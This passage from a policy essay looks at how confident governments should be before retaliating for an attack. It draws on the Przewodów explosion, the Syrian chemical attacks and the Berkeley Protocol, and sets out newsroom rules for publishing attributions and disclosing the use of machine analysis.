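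If striking the wrong target would do c times as much harm as striking the right one would do good, the government should strike only when the probability that its attribution is correct exceeds c/(c + 1). A small strike on an empty airfield might have a ratio of 3, so the government would need to be more than 75 per cent sure. A strike on a nuclear power might have a ratio of 99 or more, which raises the threshold to at least 99 per cent. Nobody can measure these ratios precisely, and officials who want to strike will be tempted to choose a low one, so they should write down the ratio before they see the latest evidence.

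A leader deciding whether to retaliate should ask for a numerical probability, because the standard vocabulary of intelligence reports is too coarse for this decision. "Very likely" covers 80 to 95 per cent, and under the nine-to-one rule a strike has an expected value of −1.0 at the bottom of that range and +0.5 at the top.

The probability also has to cover everything the decision depends on. At Przewodów, retaliating against Russia would have made sense only if Russia had fired the missile deliberately. An official who was 80 per cent sure that Russia had fired it and thought that, if so, a deliberate attack was as likely as an accident should have put the chance of a deliberate Russian attack at 40 per cent.

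Machine analysis can help leaders gather more evidence during the same delay, for example by finding a matching fragment or a second camera angle within an hour. It does harm if it raises confidence without adding evidence. If a fluent briefing convinces a government that its attribution is 95 per cent likely to be right when the evidence supports only 80 per cent, the government expects to gain 0.5 by striking but loses 1.0 on average.

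### The case for speed

Delay has drawbacks. Retaliation months after an attack may deter less, because the attacker may have concluded that nothing will happen. Evidence also disappears. Somebody filled the crater at Khan Shaykhun with concrete, and as far as outsiders can tell, the Douma cylinders no longer exist. Once people have accepted a false story, a correction reaches only some of them.

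However, deterrence works only if punishment depends on guilt. A state that expects to be punished for attacks it didn't commit has less reason to refrain from attacking. Quick retaliation didn't guarantee deterrence in Syria either. A chlorine attack that the OPCW attributed to a Syrian helicopter hit Saraqib ten months after the missiles hit Shayrat, and the Douma attack came two months after that.

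The risk of losing evidence is a reason to collect it quickly, which investigators can do without naming a culprit. Bombing the suspect's airbase may destroy flight logs that would settle the case. The danger of a false story is a reason to publish what investigators know, including what they haven't established. The AP's alert was itself false, and others had to correct it.

Speed matters most while an attack is under way, but defending against an attack requires much less attribution than punishing whoever ordered it. Air defence crews can shoot at an incoming missile without knowing who ordered the launch. Deep Cuts' *A Three Body Problem* makes a related point about the air incursions of autumn 2025, arguing that NATO needs to distinguish incidents that warrant an immediate military reaction from those that call for a more calibrated one.

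### Rules for publishing

The UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the most complete guide for open-source investigators, the Berkeley Protocol. It covers an investigation from searching and first assessment through collection, preservation and verification to analysis. An investigator who follows it saves the clip, its web address and a hash, along with the page's source code, a capture of the full page, the metadata, the surrounding comments, and a record of who collected the item and when. The investigator then verifies the source, the technical properties of the file and what the footage shows.

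The protocol is for investigations whose material may end up in court. A newsroom on deadline can't follow the whole protocol in an hour, but it can save the material immediately. The drafters finished most of their work before language models became ordinary research tools, so publishers need additional rules for machine analysis.

Publishers should state a separate finding, with its own confidence, for each question. On the day after the clinic explosion, if the checks on two of the videos had gone well, the editor might publish this:

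| Question | Finding | Confidence and reason |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | An explosion wrecked the clinic at about 21:10 | High: two residents filmed it from different places |
| Which weapon? | The fin resembles part of a missile that both armies own | Low: nobody has established where the man found it |
| Which force fired? | Not established | No direction of flight or aircraft track |
| Who gave the order, and why? | Not established | No evidence yet |

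The headline should go no further than the findings. "Explosion wrecks clinic" is accurate, but "Missile strike" is not yet supported. The CBS tweet shows how easily a careful report loses its caution in the few words most people read, and the *New York Times* had to revise its al-Ahli headline for a similar reason.

Publishers should also disclose what software did. They should name the tool, its version and the date, and publish the material and question the analyst supplied along with the full answer, so that readers can see whether the question was leading. They should also explain how a person checked the result, such as by comparing the fin with catalogue photographs. A model's answer should never count as the second source, because it may only repeat the first, as a chatbot could have done with the AP's alert on the evening of the Przewodów explosion.

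A named person should approve each attribution, and the approval should apply only to that claim on that day. The AP required a manager's approval, but an earlier approval of the source was treated as approval of the story. The reviewer should see the original footage before reading any machine summary of it, and must have the authority to hold the story. This works only if the newsroom doesn't treat the reviewer as someone to blame. The AP fired the reporter who passed on the tip and expected no discipline for the editors who published it, although a spokesperson said the agency doesn't base such decisions on isolated incidents. According to Polskie Radio (2022), the agency also began reviewing its standards on anonymous sources.

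Corrections should reach everyone who received the error, through the same channels and with the same prominence. The AP warned newsrooms within about eleven hours, but left its original story online for most of another day. Deleting a story without explanation leaves readers unable to tell what changed. Publishers should put the correction at the top of the page, quote the old claim, and explain which finding changed and why. They should also remove the error from the body of the article, which CNN did only in part with its al-Ahli analysis.
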